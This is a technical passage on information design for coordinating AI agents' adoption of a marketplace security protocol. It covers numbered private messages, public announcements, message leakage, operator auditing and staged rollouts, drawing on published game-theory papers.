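Planning for a cost 5 percent above the estimate gives up about 0.5, which is much less than the operator could lose if the policy failed. At a cost of 2.4, however, an agent adopting alone in H no longer gains anything, and the amount the operator can secure drops straight to zero, even though the formula still gives a probability of 18.5 percent and a value of 6.56. This drop cannot be detected from the average potential, so the operator has to check *b* − *c* in the most favourable state separately.

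## Writing the private messages

An operator that has computed its policy still has to put it into words, and the obvious wording fails. In the running example, the policy recommends adoption to all three agents always in H and up to 68.4 percent of the time in L. Suppose each agent simply receives the word "adopt". It then thinks H is 1 ÷ 1.684 = 59.4 percent likely. If it expects the others to stay out, its expected gain from adopting is

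0.594 × 0.4 − 0.406 × 1 = −0.169.

It is therefore an equilibrium for all three to stay out, and the operator gets 0 from a policy that should be worth 8.05.

Farhadi and Chli give this calculation, with slightly different rounding, as a warning against public announcements. They conclude that the operator should invite agents privately and in a random order. But privacy alone changes nothing here. The policy invites either everyone or no one, so an agent that privately receives "adopt" knows that the other two received it as well, just as it would after a public announcement. The random order also has no effect if the messages contain no information about it.

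Telling each agent its place in the order doesn't work either, because the agent told it is first would refuse. The messages have to make some agents confident enough of H to adopt alone. The rest must not know their own place, but they must think it likely enough that others adopt before them.

### Numbered messages

The proof that an operator can secure any outcome that passes the ordering test contains a recipe for such messages. Morris and colleagues give it for any number of agents. With three agents and an all-or-none policy, it works as follows:

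1. The operator looks up the state and draws whether to recommend adoption. If the answer is no, it sends everyone "don't adopt".
2. If the answer is yes and the state is H, there is a small chance that the operator sends all three agents the same low number, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability.
3. In all other cases where the answer is yes, the operator draws a common integer (0, 1, 2 and so on) and a random order of the agents. It sends each agent the common integer plus that agent's place in the order.

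Every number means "adopt". If the common integer is 411 and the order is 2, 3, 1, then agent 2 receives 412, agent 3 receives 413 and agent 1 receives 414. No agent sees the common integer, the order or anyone else's number. (Agents that compare numbers can undo the construction, so it suits only agents that keep their messages to themselves.)

The common integer follows a geometric distribution, in which each integer is slightly less likely than the one before. With parameter *η* (eta), the integer *m* has probability *η*(1 − *η*)^*m*, and the average is (1 − *η*)/*η*. A small *η* spreads the draw over a wide range.

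Suppose the operator recommends adoption 65 percent of the time in L, sets aside a total probability of 0.01 for the identical low numbers, and uses *η* = 0.001. An agent adopts alone if it thinks the probability of H is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Ordinary draws very rarely produce a 1 or a 2, so an agent that receives one of these numbers has probably received it in a set-aside case, and those occur only in H. It thinks H is 98 percent likely if it holds a 1 and 96 percent likely if it holds a 2. In either case, it adopts regardless of what it expects the others to do.

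Now take an agent that holds 413. It came first if the common integer was 412, second if it was 411, and third if it was 410. These integers are almost equally likely, so the number tells the agent almost nothing about its place. Suppose every holder of a lower number adopts. Ordinary draws have a total probability of 0.49 in H and 0.325 in L, so the three places contribute

- first: 0.49 × 0.4 − 0.325 × 1 = −0.129
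- second: 0.49 × 0.65 − 0.325 × 0.95 = 0.010
- third: 0.49 × 0.9 − 0.325 × 0.9 = 0.149

The total is about 0.03, so the agent gains by adopting. The total is the sum from the ordering test, with a little of H removed to account for the set-aside cases.

The same calculation applies to every number from 3 upwards. Holders of 1 and 2 adopt regardless, so holders of 3 adopt, so holders of 4 adopt, and so on. An agent told "don't adopt" knows that the state is L and doesn't adopt. This is the only equilibrium, and the operator gets 7.95.

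The low numbers need special treatment because the agents who hold them can't have come in every place in the order. A holder of 1 must have come first in any ordinary draw, and a holder of 2 can't have come third, the most favourable place. With N agents, the recipe therefore needs N − 1 of these low numbers. The two-investor example needs only one, and the operator draws the order with the uneven odds from the ordering test.

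### How long the chain has to be

With these parameters the common integer averages 999, so a typical agent adopts because of a chain of about a thousand steps. If agents follow the chain only as far as number 20 and otherwise stay out, they adopt on about 3 percent of invitations. The policy is then worth less than 0.3 to the operator, while publishing the state would be worth 6.

Most of this length comes from a shortcut in the proof. To ensure that holders of low numbers adopt alone, Morris and colleagues use a simple lower bound on these holders' belief in H. In this example the bound is 83 percent, well below the true figures of 98 and 96 percent. An operator that calculates the beliefs directly can use a much larger *η*, which shortens the chain.

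| How often everyone is invited in L | Probability set aside | *η* | Average common integer | Operator's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 999 | 7.95 |
| 65% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 16 | 7.95 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.019 | 52 | 7.50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 7.50 |

The first and third rows satisfy the proof's bound. Every agent that holds a number still gains by adopting in the second and fourth rows, which don't satisfy it. In the second row, agents that stop at number 20 would adopt on about 70 percent of invitations.

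The chain can also be finite. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Supplement to “Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games”*, note that the operator can draw the common integer from a finite list, with each integer equally likely. The list must be longer if the first-mover state is rarer, if an agent gains only slightly from adopting alone in that state, or if the outcome barely passes the ordering test. In the running example, a list from 0 to 9 is long enough to achieve a value of 7.95 if the operator sets aside 0.024, and no agent then receives a number above 12.

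### A policy with three numbers

The operator can shorten the chain much further by designing the messages for this example instead of using a recipe that works for every game. The following policy uses only the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the operator decides at random which agent gets which number.

| Messages | In H | In L |
|---|---|---|
| One agent gets 1, one gets 2, one gets 3 | 100% | 38% |
| One agent gets 2, two get 3 | Never | 27% |
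| Everyone gets "don't adopt" | Never | 35% |

A holder of 1 thinks H is 1 ÷ 1.38 = 72.5 percent likely, just above the 71.4 percent it needs to adopt alone. A holder of 2 can then count on any holder of 1. There always is one in H, but in L there is one only in the 38 percent of cases in the table's first row. Up to a positive factor, its expected gain is

0.65 − 0.38 × 0.95 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.019.

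A holder of 3 can count on everyone with a lower number. In the 27 percent of L cases in the second row, two agents hold a 3 and each has only one adopter before it. The corresponding sum is

0.9 − 0.38 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.045.

All three numbers lead to adoption after three steps of reasoning, and the operator gets 7.95, the same as with the thousand-step version.

The next table shows what the operator can approach with different limits on the numbers, if each number means the same thing to every agent.

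| Numbers available | How often the operator can invite everyone in L | Operator's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as a public "adopt") | 40% | 7.20 |
| 2 | 58.6% | 7.76 |
| 3 | 67.9% | 8.04 |
| No limit | 68.4% | 8.05 |

So in this example nearly all the benefit of private messages comes from the first two or three numbers. Morris and colleagues report similar results in other special cases. Mathevet, Perego and Taneva found a best policy with at most three messages per player for a game with two identical players and two states. Li, Song and Zhao (2023) worked out the best policy for any limit on messages in games where people decide whether to attack a political regime. Nobody has a general formula for the fewest messages an outcome requires, which Morris and colleagues list as an open problem.

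In the running example, the tighter constraint is the agents' small gain from adopting. Under the three-number policy, a holder of 2 expects to gain only about 0.012 by adopting, so the chain breaks if the true cost of adopting is 2.02 instead of 2. The operator can increase this margin by inviting agents less often in L. For instance, it could use the first row of messages in 25 percent of L cases, the second row in another 25 percent, and "don't adopt" in the remaining half. This lowers the operator's value to 7.50, but every invited agent then expects to gain at least 0.108, and the policy still works at a cost of up to about 2.1.

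### When the first-mover state is rare

A small set of numbers is enough in the example because H occurs half the time. When first-mover states are rare, limiting the number of different messages can make the method fail. Morris and colleagues prove this for games in which adopting alone makes an agent strictly worse off in every state except the first-mover state. For any fixed limit on the number of different messages each agent can receive, the worst equilibrium of every policy approaches one in which nobody adopts as the first-mover state becomes rarer.

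In the earlier case, an agent gains −1, 0.2 or 1.4 from adopting when none, one or both of the others adopt. If H replaces this common state 1 percent of the time, an operator with unlimited messages can always get everyone to adopt. With three numbers of the kind used above, it can get full adoption in only about 2.4 percent of the common cases.

Each additional number extends adoption to more cases, because the agents who come later in an order gain more than the first one loses. Adoption therefore accelerates along the chain. About 15 numbers cover every case if H, the first-mover state, occurs 1 percent of the time, and about 24 if it occurs 0.1 percent of the time. That is still manageable, but agents have to follow a longer chain when H is rarer.

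### Adjusting instead of reasoning

A long chain of reasoning is a problem only if agents have to work through it before they choose. The worst equilibrium is also where agents end up if they start with no adoption and repeatedly respond to what the others have been doing. If the operator runs the three-number policy every month and reports how holders of each number behaved, agents can learn to adopt without thinking about one another's reasoning. In the first month, only holders of 1 adopt. In the second, holders of 2 see from the report that holders of 1 adopted, so they adopt too, and holders of 3 follow in the third. This works only if agents can reconsider their decision each month and the operator keeps the same policy throughout. Because each step takes a month, the thousand-step version would take about eighty years.

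Software agents could also simulate the whole adjustment before choosing. The induction is easy to check because it repeats the same step, so agents may find it harder to trust the others to follow the argument than to follow it themselves. Experiments would be needed to find out how far actual AI agents get through the induction.

The chain can tolerate a few mistakes. Under the three-number policy, an agent still gains by adopting even if each lower-numbered agent fails to adopt up to about 7 percent of the time, provided these failures are unrelated to the state. Independent mistakes at this rate don't build up along the chain, because each agent only needs to expect that those before it will usually adopt. But if all agents stop reasoning at the same number, no agent above that number adopts.

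### Noisy scores

Numbers like 413 have no natural meaning on a marketplace, so an operator might prefer to send each agent something that resembles a threat score. *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) provides a version with such messages. It borrows from the global games of Carlsson and van Damme, in which each player observes the payoffs with slight noise.

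In the model, the state lies on a continuous scale, and the gain from adopting rises with the state. The operator publicly announces whether the state is above a threshold. If it is, the operator draws a hidden value and sends each agent a private score equal to that value plus a small random error. The hidden value lies in a top range only if the state is so high that adopting is worthwhile even when no other agent adopts. Below that range, the hidden value reveals nothing more about the state.

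In one possible version for the running example, the operator announces in 35 percent of L cases that nobody should adopt. In a subset of H cases with total probability 0.02, it draws a hidden value between 0.98 and 1. In all other cases, it draws the hidden value uniformly between 0.175 and 0.98. Each agent's score is the hidden value plus an error of up to 0.01 in either direction.

An agent with a score above 0.99 is certain of H and would adopt even alone. An agent with a slightly lower score knows that others may have higher scores and expects those agents to adopt. At most scores, an agent is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest of the three, which has the same effect as the random order in the numbered messages. The agent therefore gains just enough on average to adopt, and adoption spreads down the scale to the lowest score.

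One advantage of scores is that the design depends very little on the details of the game. Morris and colleagues show that once the operator has found the right threshold, the same construction works for every game in their class. Their proof covers identical agents in a population so large that no single agent matters, and they only sketch how to extend it to a finite number of agents that may differ.

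Agents still need long chains of reasoning when the messages are scores. In the version above, any two agents' scores differ by at most 0.02, so each step of the argument can lower the score at which agents adopt by at most 0.02. Getting from the top of the scale to the bottom takes at least 40 steps. Larger errors would shorten the chain, but they would require a wider top range, which uses up more of H and leaves less to offset the losses in L. For three agents and two states, the three-number policy is simpler to follow and equally valuable.

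The scores could also mislead agents that treat them as ordinary threat ratings. Below the top range, a score of 0.9 is no stronger evidence of impersonation than a score of 0.3. The operator has to publish how it generates the scores, or agents may draw conclusions that the calculation doesn't account for.

### Holding the operator to its rule

All of these policies assume that the operator follows its published rule after it learns the state, but on a real marketplace it would be tempted to cheat. Whenever the state is L and the rule calls for "don't adopt", the operator gets 0 by obeying and 6 by sending invitations instead. If agents kept believing the rule, cheating every time would raise the operator's average value from 7.95 to 9.

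Once agents expect this, an invitation tells them nothing, and the worst equilibrium again has no adopters.

Much less suspicion can break the chain. The most useful lie in L is to send everyone the number 1, because a holder of 1 is supposed to adopt whatever the others do. Under the three-number policy worth 7.95, holders of 1 stop adopting alone if they suspect that the operator tells this lie in more than about 0.7 percent of L cases. In the thousand-step version, the limit is about 0.4 percent, because truthful 1s are so rare that a few false ones outweigh them. The more cautious three-number policy, worth 7.50, tolerates suspicion of up to 5 percent. An operator whose promises are hard to verify therefore has another reason to accept a lower value.

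Checking the operator's record won't catch cheating quickly. If the operator invites everyone in every L case instead of 65 percent of them, seven L cases in a row with invitations would be strong evidence of cheating, since an honest operator would produce such a run only about 5 percent of the time. But if the operator raises the rate only from 65 to 75 percent, an auditor would need about 130 L cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. With one draw a month and L occurring half the time, that takes more than twenty years.

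The operator therefore needs to make each individual draw verifiable. One way is to combine sealed records with public randomness:

1. The operator publishes the rule as a program, together with an exact definition of each state, such as the number of impersonation attempts per million transactions that counts as common.
2. After measuring the state, it seals its measurement and a secret random number by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of both. The fingerprint reveals neither, but the operator can't change them later without the fingerprint failing to match.
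3. An independent source then publishes a random number that the operator could neither predict nor influence.
4. The program uses the state and the two random numbers to generate every agent's message.
5. Once the agents have chosen, an auditor opens the sealed record, runs the program again and compares the results with the messages that agents actually received.

The secret number stops agents from working out one another's messages, and the public number stops the operator from choosing a draw it likes. The auditor has to check the numbers as well as the decision to invite, because an operator could follow the invitation rule and still hand out too many 1s.

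The procedure can't prove that the operator measured the state honestly. An operator that records L as H can follow every later step and still send invitations every time. The auditor therefore needs access to the detection logs and preferably some independent evidence, such as fraud reports from the businesses. The states also need a precise definition, because an operator that can decide afterwards what counts as an impersonation attempt can choose the state.

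If the auditor publishes the state soon after agents adopt the protocol, those that adopted in L will learn that adopting has left them worse off and may switch the protocol off. The auditor could instead confirm immediately that the operator followed the rule, and publish each state only after the period it applies to has ended.

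## Using public announcements when agents share messages or know things already

Private messages are useful only while they stay private, and AI agents have many ways to compare them. Two agents may belong to the same business, write to the same log, or ask each other what the operator said. An agent that holds a 1 even has a reason to share it, since it will adopt the standard anyway and gains more if the others do too.

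### What a leak does to numbered messages

Suppose all three agents in the running example always read one another's numbers. Under the thousand-step version of the policy, which sends numbers such as 413, agents that see three consecutive numbers learn only that the operator has recommended adoption. They then think H is 60 percent likely, which is below the 71 percent an agent needs to adopt alone. In the worst equilibrium, they therefore adopt only in the rare set-aside cases, and the operator's value falls from 7.95 to 0.12.

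The three-number policy holds up much better. If the agents see a 1 among their numbers, they think H is 72.5 percent likely and they all adopt. If they see a 2 and two 3s, they know the state is L and stay out. The operator's value falls only to 7.14.

But a partial leak can do more damage to this policy than a complete one. Suppose the holder of a 1 tells the others 7 percent of the time, and everyone knows this. An agent that holds a 2 and hears nothing now thinks it slightly less likely that anyone holds a 1. Its expected gain, already tiny, turns negative, so it doesn't adopt, and neither do the holders of 3s. Unless the holder of the 1 tells the others, it adopts alone, and the operator's value falls to about 1.8. The more cautious three-number policy, worth 7.50, keeps all its adopters as long as holders of 1s tell the others less than about 30 percent of the time.

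### What the operator can guarantee

In the supplement to their paper, Morris and colleagues ask what an operator can guarantee without knowing how messages will spread. After the operator chooses its policy, a sharing procedure takes in all the messages and can send each agent extra signals based on them. These signals can reveal every message, reveal some messages some of the time, or give only vague hints. They can't make an agent forget its own message, and they can't add information about the state beyond what the messages reveal. The agents then play the worst equilibrium. Morris and colleagues prove that under the sharing procedure that is worst for the operator, the operator can do no better than make a public announcement.

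One half of the proof shows that private messages can't guarantee the operator more than public announcements can. Whatever messages the operator sends, the sharing procedure could reveal all of them to everyone. The agents would then know exactly what they would have known if the operator had published the messages, so the operator would get no more than it would from some public policy.

The other half shows that sharing can't hurt a public policy. All the agents already have the same message, so they can't learn anything more about the state by sharing. They can only get random signals to coordinate on, such as the results of private coin tosses. Under complementarity, these signals can't reduce adoption below the worst equilibrium, because the procedure for finding that equilibrium works the same way whatever signals the agents receive.

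In the running example, all three agents have the same belief after a public announcement, so none will adopt first unless it thinks the probability of H is above 5/7, the threshold above which adopting alone is worthwhile. The best public announcement policy therefore always recommends adoption in H and recommends it with a probability *p* of just under 0.4 in L, which gives a value just under 7.2.

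With secret messages the operator's payoff can approach 8.05, so secrecy is worth at most 0.85. If keeping the messages secret would reduce the payoff by more than that, a public announcement is better. The announcement still achieves more than half of the possible gain over publishing the state, which yields 6.

Secrecy has this value because a public announcement, unlike a hidden order, can't use the later agents' gains to persuade the first.

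This matters less if the agents differ. Suppose their costs are 1.8, 2 and 2.2 instead of 2 each. After a public recommendation, the agent with the lowest cost will adopt first if *p* is below 0.75. The next will follow if *p* is below 0.68, and the last if it is below 0.64. The operator can therefore publicly recommend adoption in L almost 64 percent of the time, for a value of about 7.9. In the two-investor example of Morris and colleagues, public messages secure just under 9/7 ≈ 1.29 investments, compared with just under 1.5 for private ones.

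The guarantee holds when agents share the operator's messages with each other, but it doesn't cover new facts they learn elsewhere. As the earlier security firm example showed, outside evidence about the state can make a public policy fail if the policy leaves agents close to indifferent.

### When messages travel only along known links

An operator often knows which agents can read one another's messages, so planning for the worst case may be too pessimistic. *Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) characterizes the possible outcomes when each agent sees every message that can reach it along a network. Each agent must be willing to follow its own recommendation even after seeing those of all the agents whose messages reach it, which is a stricter version of obedience. If everyone is connected to everyone, all information is public. Extra links can help a sender that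 reaches some agents only through others, but they never help an operator that writes to every agent directly, and may hurt it.

The effect of a link also depends on whether agents forward what they hear. In *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025), agents see their immediate neighbours' messages but don't pass them on. In the paper's example, a company needs five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients initially think the software is good with probability 1/3 and adopt it if that probability rises to at least 1/2.

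| Who sees whose messages | Chance that at least five adopt |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees anyone else's | 14/15 |
| Four pairs share, and one client is alone | 8/9 |
| Each client on a circle sees both neighbours' | 14/15 |
| Everyone sees everyone's | 2/3 |

The circle has more than twice as many links as the pairs, yet it does not lower the company's chance of success. But if the clients on the circle forwarded everything, every message would reach everyone and that chance would drop to 2/3. Software agents can forward messages easily, so an operator should hesitate to rely on a network being loosely connected.

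Messages may also be shared in only one direction, as when a vendor's supervising agent reads everything its other agents receive. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) gives an example in which a sender needs two of three receivers to adopt. With private messages, the sender always succeeds. If one receiver also sees the other two's messages, the sender succeeds 5/6 of the time. If the receivers form a chain, in which each sees the messages of everyone below it, the sender succeeds 3/4 of the time, which it can achieve by sending everyone the same message. The paper also gives a fast method for finding the best policy in such hierarchies when the sender cares only about the number of adopters. If it matters which receivers adopt, the problem can be computationally hard even when no chain is longer than three.

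These studies all assume that receivers do what the sender prefers whenever more than one choice is consistent with its policy, and in the last two a receiver's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do. They show how links limit persuasion but give no guarantee about the worst equilibrium. The assumption makes a large difference in games like the operator's. *Organized Information Transmission* (Mathevet and Taneva, 2022) shows that with two actions and complementarity, an optimistic designer loses nothing by passing information through a single meeting or down a chain of delegates. The running example fits this result because its optimistic policy is to recommend adoption to everyone every time, which reveals nothing and needs no secrecy.

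Agents may also choose what to pass on. In *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024), receivers forward a message only if it has persuaded them. A risk-neutral sender then cannot do better than a public announcement unless the more sceptical receivers are sufficiently better connected than the rest. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (Murayama, 2025) finds that agents in some coordination games share less than would be efficient. An operator that plans for the most harmful sharing may therefore be guarding against something its agents would not do.

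### Keeping messages apart or planning for leaks

The choice depends mainly on how likely a partial leak is. The three-number policy is worth 7.95 if the messages stay private, and about 1.8 if holders of 1s speak up 7 percent of the time. Publicly recommending adoption in L 39 percent of the time is worth 7.17 in both cases. If these are the only two possibilities, the operator should use private messages only if it is at least 87 percent sure they will stay private.

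The operator can make leaks less likely to matter by making it hard for agents to prove which message they received. Every adopter gains when others adopt, so an agent that received a 3 has as much reason to claim a 1 as an agent that did receive a 1. Other agents should therefore ignore such claims unless they come with proof. A digital signature that any agent can check would provide that proof. The operator could instead authenticate each message with a secret key that it shares only with the recipient. The recipient could then verify the message but couldn't prove to others that the operator sent it, because the recipient could have used the key to produce the same authentication code.

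This doesn't help with agents that share an owner, because they have no reason to lie to one another. If their messages reach a common log, the operator should treat those agents as one receiver when designing its messages. If the operator can't tell which agents share an owner, or if agents routinely forward their instructions to other agents, it should design for leakage from the start.

### Agents with evidence of their own

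A public announcement reaches agents that already know different things. On the marketplace, each business sees the impersonation attempts against itself. Suppose each agent's log looks either busy or quiet and indicates the correct state 60 percent of the time, independently for each agent. The operator always publicly recommends adoption in state H and does so with probability *p* in state L.

An agent with a busy log thinks H is more likely than the announcement alone suggests, so it will adopt alone if *p* is below 0.6. An agent with a quiet log can then count on any agents with busy logs. Each of the others has one 60 percent of the time in H and 40 percent of the time in L, so the agent's gain averages 0.7 in H and −0.96 in L. It adopts if

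0.4 × 0.7 − *p* × 0.6 × 0.96 > 0,

which holds if *p* is below about 0.486. The operator can therefore recommend adoption in L more often than the 40 percent it could manage with uninformed agents. The logs do part of the work of the numbered messages, because some agents are confident enough to go first and the others can't tell who they are.

| How often a log is right | Highest *p* at which everyone adopts | Operator's value |
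|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 40% | 7.20 |
| 57% | 53% | 7.59 |
| 60% | 49% | 7.46 |
| 70% | 33% | 6.99 |
| 80% | 20% | 6.61 |

Logs that are right more than about 65 percent of the time hurt the operator overall, because an agent whose log reports nothing becomes too hard to persuade.

The agents can also undo the benefit by comparing logs. If they pool their logs under the 60 percent policy, they adopt only when at least two of the three are busy. The operator's value then falls from 7.46 to 4.40, below the 6 it would get by publishing the state. To guard against any sharing of logs, the operator has to make adoption worthwhile even for an agent that knows all three are quiet. It can then recommend adoption in L less than 12 percent of the time, which gives a value of about 6.36.

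### Predictable actions and diverse beliefs

*Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies public announcements to privately informed agents in general. Its main example is a group of investors deciding whether to fund a bank that may default. Inostroza and Pavan also name standards adoption as an application.

For a protocol, the state *θ* (theta) is its readiness. The standard takes hold if the share of agents that adopt it is above 1 − *θ*, so at a readiness of 0.7 it needs more than 30 percent of them. It always succeeds if readiness is above 1 and always fails if readiness is 0 or below. Adopters gain if the standard takes hold and lose if it doesn't. There are so many agents that no single agent's choice affects the outcome, and each has its own noisy estimate of *θ*. The operator makes one public announcement and expects the agents to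 respond in the way that is worst for the operator.

Inostroza and Pavan prove that the operator loses nothing by having all agents take the same action. Starting from any policy, the operator can work out, for each state and announcement, whether the standard would succeed under the agents' worst response, and add this forecast to the announcement. A favourable forecast rules out only cases in which adopters would have lost, so every agent that would have adopted before still does. The rest now know that the standard will succeed, so they adopt too. Their companion manuscript extends the result to finite groups, agents with different payoffs and agents that can reason only a limited number of steps ahead.

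The agents can then predict one another's actions, but they should not all hold the same beliefs about readiness. An agent that adopts must not be able to tell whether the others are adopting because they think success is likely even without help, or because they are relying on one another. If the operator published the exact readiness, this uncertainty would disappear, and in the worst equilibrium agents would adopt only when readiness was above 1.

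This example shows how much private estimates matter. Suppose an agent adopts the standard if it thinks the standard has more than a 60 percent chance of taking hold, and the operator announces "ready" whenever readiness is above some cutoff. The table gives the lowest cutoff at which everyone adopts after that announcement.

| Possible readiness, all values equally likely | Agents have no estimates | Each agent's estimate is within 0.05 of the truth |
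|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| −0.2 to 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Without private estimates, all agents hold the same beliefs, and none adopts unless readiness is at least 60 percent likely to be above 1. The operator can arrange this more easily when these first-mover states are common. With private estimates, confidence spreads from agents with high estimates to agents with lower ones, and the cutoff no longer depends on how common first-mover states are. Private estimates therefore help the operator when first-mover states are rare and hinder it when they are common.

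### When a pass/fail notice is enough

The announcement in this example is a pass/fail notice, which tells agents whether the protocol is ready but not how ready it is. Inostroza and Pavan show that if a higher estimate is always better news about readiness, the operator can't improve on such a notice by adding detail. Under that condition, no public announcement can change which agents are more optimistic than others.

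The paper also gives an example in which detail helps. Readiness is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2, and an agent needs a chance of success slightly above one-half, say 52 percent, to adopt. Each agent gets a high or a low reading. If the operator announces a plain pass for every readiness above 0, all agents think there is a 50 percent chance that readiness is above 1, whatever their reading, so none will adopt first. The operator can fix this by also saying whether readiness is between 5/6 and 7/6. If it is outside this range, agents with high readings think readiness is above 1 with probability 8/15, or about 53 percent, so they adopt and the others follow. If it is inside, agents with low readings put the probability at two-thirds and adopt first. An operator will rarely know its agents' evidence in this much detail, so a plain notice is a sensible default.

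The rule behind the notice doesn't have to be a single cutoff. In the case above, with estimates accurate to within 0.05, the operator can pass protocols with readiness between 0.52 and 0.54 as well as those above 0.56. It must fail those in between, along with a narrow range just above 0.56 so that the agents' gains are strictly positive. With a single cutoff, the agent closest to refusing has an estimate of 0.61, so it already knows that readiness is at least 0.56. Passing protocols well below that level therefore doesn't affect its decision, but passing those just below it would deter agents with slightly lower estimates.

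Inostroza and Pavan find that if the operator values success equally at every level of readiness and agents' estimates are very accurate, the best rule alternates between passing and failing protocols across many narrow bands of readiness. A single cutoff is best if the value of success rises fast enough with readiness and the agent closest to refusing can't rule out that the protocol is bound to fail. A single cutoff is also more practical for a certification notice, because vendors would find it hard to accept a rule that passes a protocol at 0.53 and fails a better one at 0.55. The extra band here covers only 0.02 of the readiness scale.

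A real notice would state the cutoff, the test behind it and the result, but not the score. The operator would need to know fairly well how accurate the agents' own estimates are, and Inostroza and Pavan leave the case where it doesn't for future work. The agents would also have to keep their estimates private. If a large group pooled them, it would learn the readiness almost exactly, and the protocol could then get no adopters even after a pass at 0.6.

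## Rolling the standard out over time

So far, each agent has decided once, at the same time as the others and without seeing their choices. A marketplace would more likely introduce a protocol over several months. Agents would see how many others had adopted it, and many could later switch it on or off. Under these conditions, public information can sometimes achieve what previously required private messages.

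### Deciding in turn

The ordering test also puts agents in a sequence, but only as part of a calculation. In a real staged rollout, the first agent has a new reason to adopt, because later agents will see what it did and may follow.

Suppose the operator's rule is to recommend adoption publicly, always in H and about 82 percent of the time in L. After a recommendation, the three agents think H is 55 percent likely. An agent's gain from adopting is then −0.23 if neither of the others adopts, −0.07 if one does and 0.09 if both do. If the agents choose simultaneously, nobody adopting is an equilibrium.

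The agents could instead decide in turn, each seeing the earlier decisions and unable to reverse its own. Agent 3 adopts only if both of the others have. Agent 2 knows this, so it adopts if agent 1 has. If agent 1 adopts, the other two follow and it earns 0.09, so it adopts. All three adopting is the only outcome if the agents reason backwards from the last decision. The same reasoning works at any belief in H above one half, so the operator could recommend adoption almost always and get close to 9. When the agents choose simultaneously, it can approach 8.05 at best.

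This puts the early adopters at a loss at first. If the agents decide a month apart and the gains are monthly, agent 1 loses 0.30 before the others have joined and needs between three and four months of full adoption to recover it. If the operator recommended adoption 95 percent of the time in L, agent 1 would need about 18 months. Agent 1 must also trust the others to follow. At a belief of 0.55, it adopts only if it thinks each later agent is at least 80 percent likely to follow when following benefits that agent.

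Basak and Zhou (2020) note in *Diffusing Coordination Risk* that backward reasoning of this kind leads any finite number of fully informed agents to the outcome they prefer. But this reasoning becomes less convincing as the number of agents grows. Among thousands of businesses, one that stays out hardly changes the adoption count, so no business has much reason to think its decision will keep the sequence going.

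### A promise to speak if adoption falters

*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) proposes a policy for populations so large that no single agent affects the total. Each agent sees the current share of adopters and everything the operator has announced, but can reconsider its choice only at random moments. The gain from adopting rises with the share of adopters, and there is at least one first-mover state.

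An agent's choice lasts until its next chance to reconsider, so it needs to predict how many others will adopt in the meantime. If it is patient, meaning that it barely discounts payoffs over that period, its choice depends on the average share of adopters it expects. This average is halfway between today's share and the share the population is moving towards.

In a large population with the running example's payoffs and a belief of 0.55 in H, the gain from adopting is −0.23 plus 0.32 times the share of adopters. Suppose 75 percent have already adopted. If everyone who reconsiders from now on adopts, an agent can expect an average share of 87.5 percent and a gain of 0.05. If everyone who reconsiders leaves, it can expect an average share of 37.5 percent and a loss of 0.11. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so publishing the adoption count is not enough to sustain adoption.

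The operator therefore also promises to respond if adoption falls behind a moving target, which is the share of adopters there would be if every agent adopted at its first opportunity. The operator says nothing while adoption stays close to the target. If adoption falls short by more than a small tolerance, the operator releases a public signal about the state and starts a new target from the current share.

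The signal usually makes agents slightly more confident of H, but occasionally makes them noticeably less confident. In the example, it could raise the belief from 0.55 to 0.5503 with 98 percent probability, and otherwise lower it to 0.536. The operator could do this by publishing a note of concern 2.0 percent of the time in H and 2.1 percent of the time in L. Under Bayes' rule, the average belief must stay at 0.55, so a rise this likely must be much smaller than the possible fall.

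Koh and colleagues call this an informational put, after the put option, which is a contract that protects an investor against a fall in price. Agents are similarly protected against a fall in adoption because they expect the operator to correct it.

### How small signals add up

A rise of 0.0003 in agents' beliefs works because agents also expect further signals if adoption keeps falling. A rise that small would rarely change anyone's mind by itself.

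At 75 percent adoption, a patient agent with a belief above 0.621 adopts even if it expects everyone who reconsiders to leave. If others started leaving when beliefs were just below that threshold, the operator would send a signal that would very probably push beliefs above it. Agents would then adopt regardless of what they expected others to do, so the departures would be brief. An agent with a belief just below the threshold therefore also gains by adopting now.

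Agents with slightly lower beliefs still can count on everyone adopting after a good signal, because it would move them into the range where we already know everyone adopts. Repeating the argument extends the range down to 0.521, the belief below which adopting loses money even if everyone else joins. The belief of 0.55 is above that limit, so leaving is no longer an equilibrium.

If the operator tolerates too large a shortfall, adoption may fall so far that a small rise in confidence can't restore it. For this to work, the bad signal must also be rare enough that agents would still adopt now even if they expected everyone to abandon the standard after that signal.

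With the signal sizes in Koh and colleagues' proof, reaching a belief of 0.55 takes roughly 200 rounds of reasoning, and the operator must respond to a shortfall of less than 0.1 percent of the population. These sizes are sufficient rather than necessary, but they show how closely agents must watch for small changes. A business that rounds its estimates to the nearest percent would miss such a signal.

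### Why the operator keeps the promise

A promise to release information is useful only if agents believe the operator will keep it. The one-shot policies needed audits or sealed records to hold the operator to its rule. Here the operator can instead design the signals so that it has no reason to withhold them.

Suppose the operator threatened to run a test that would occasionally prove the state to be L. The test would give agents the best possible chance of good news, and the chain of reasoning would still work. But if adoption faltered, the operator would hesitate to run the test, because proof of L would end adoption permanently.

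The signal above avoids this problem because its bad version lowers the belief only to 0.536, halfway to the limit of 0.521. At 0.536, the same promise still makes every agent adopt, so adoption recovers after either version and the operator loses nothing by sending the signal.

Koh and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the worst equilibrium of this policy gives the operator a value equal or arbitrarily close to that of the best equilibrium of any public policy. If agents would benefit from adopting when everyone else adopts at the first opportunity, then everyone does so in every equilibrium. The operator also never gains more than a negligible amount by abandoning the policy partway through. Planning for the worst equilibrium therefore doesn't meaningfully reduce the operator's value in such a rollout, whereas in the one-shot game it lowers that value from 9 to 8.05.

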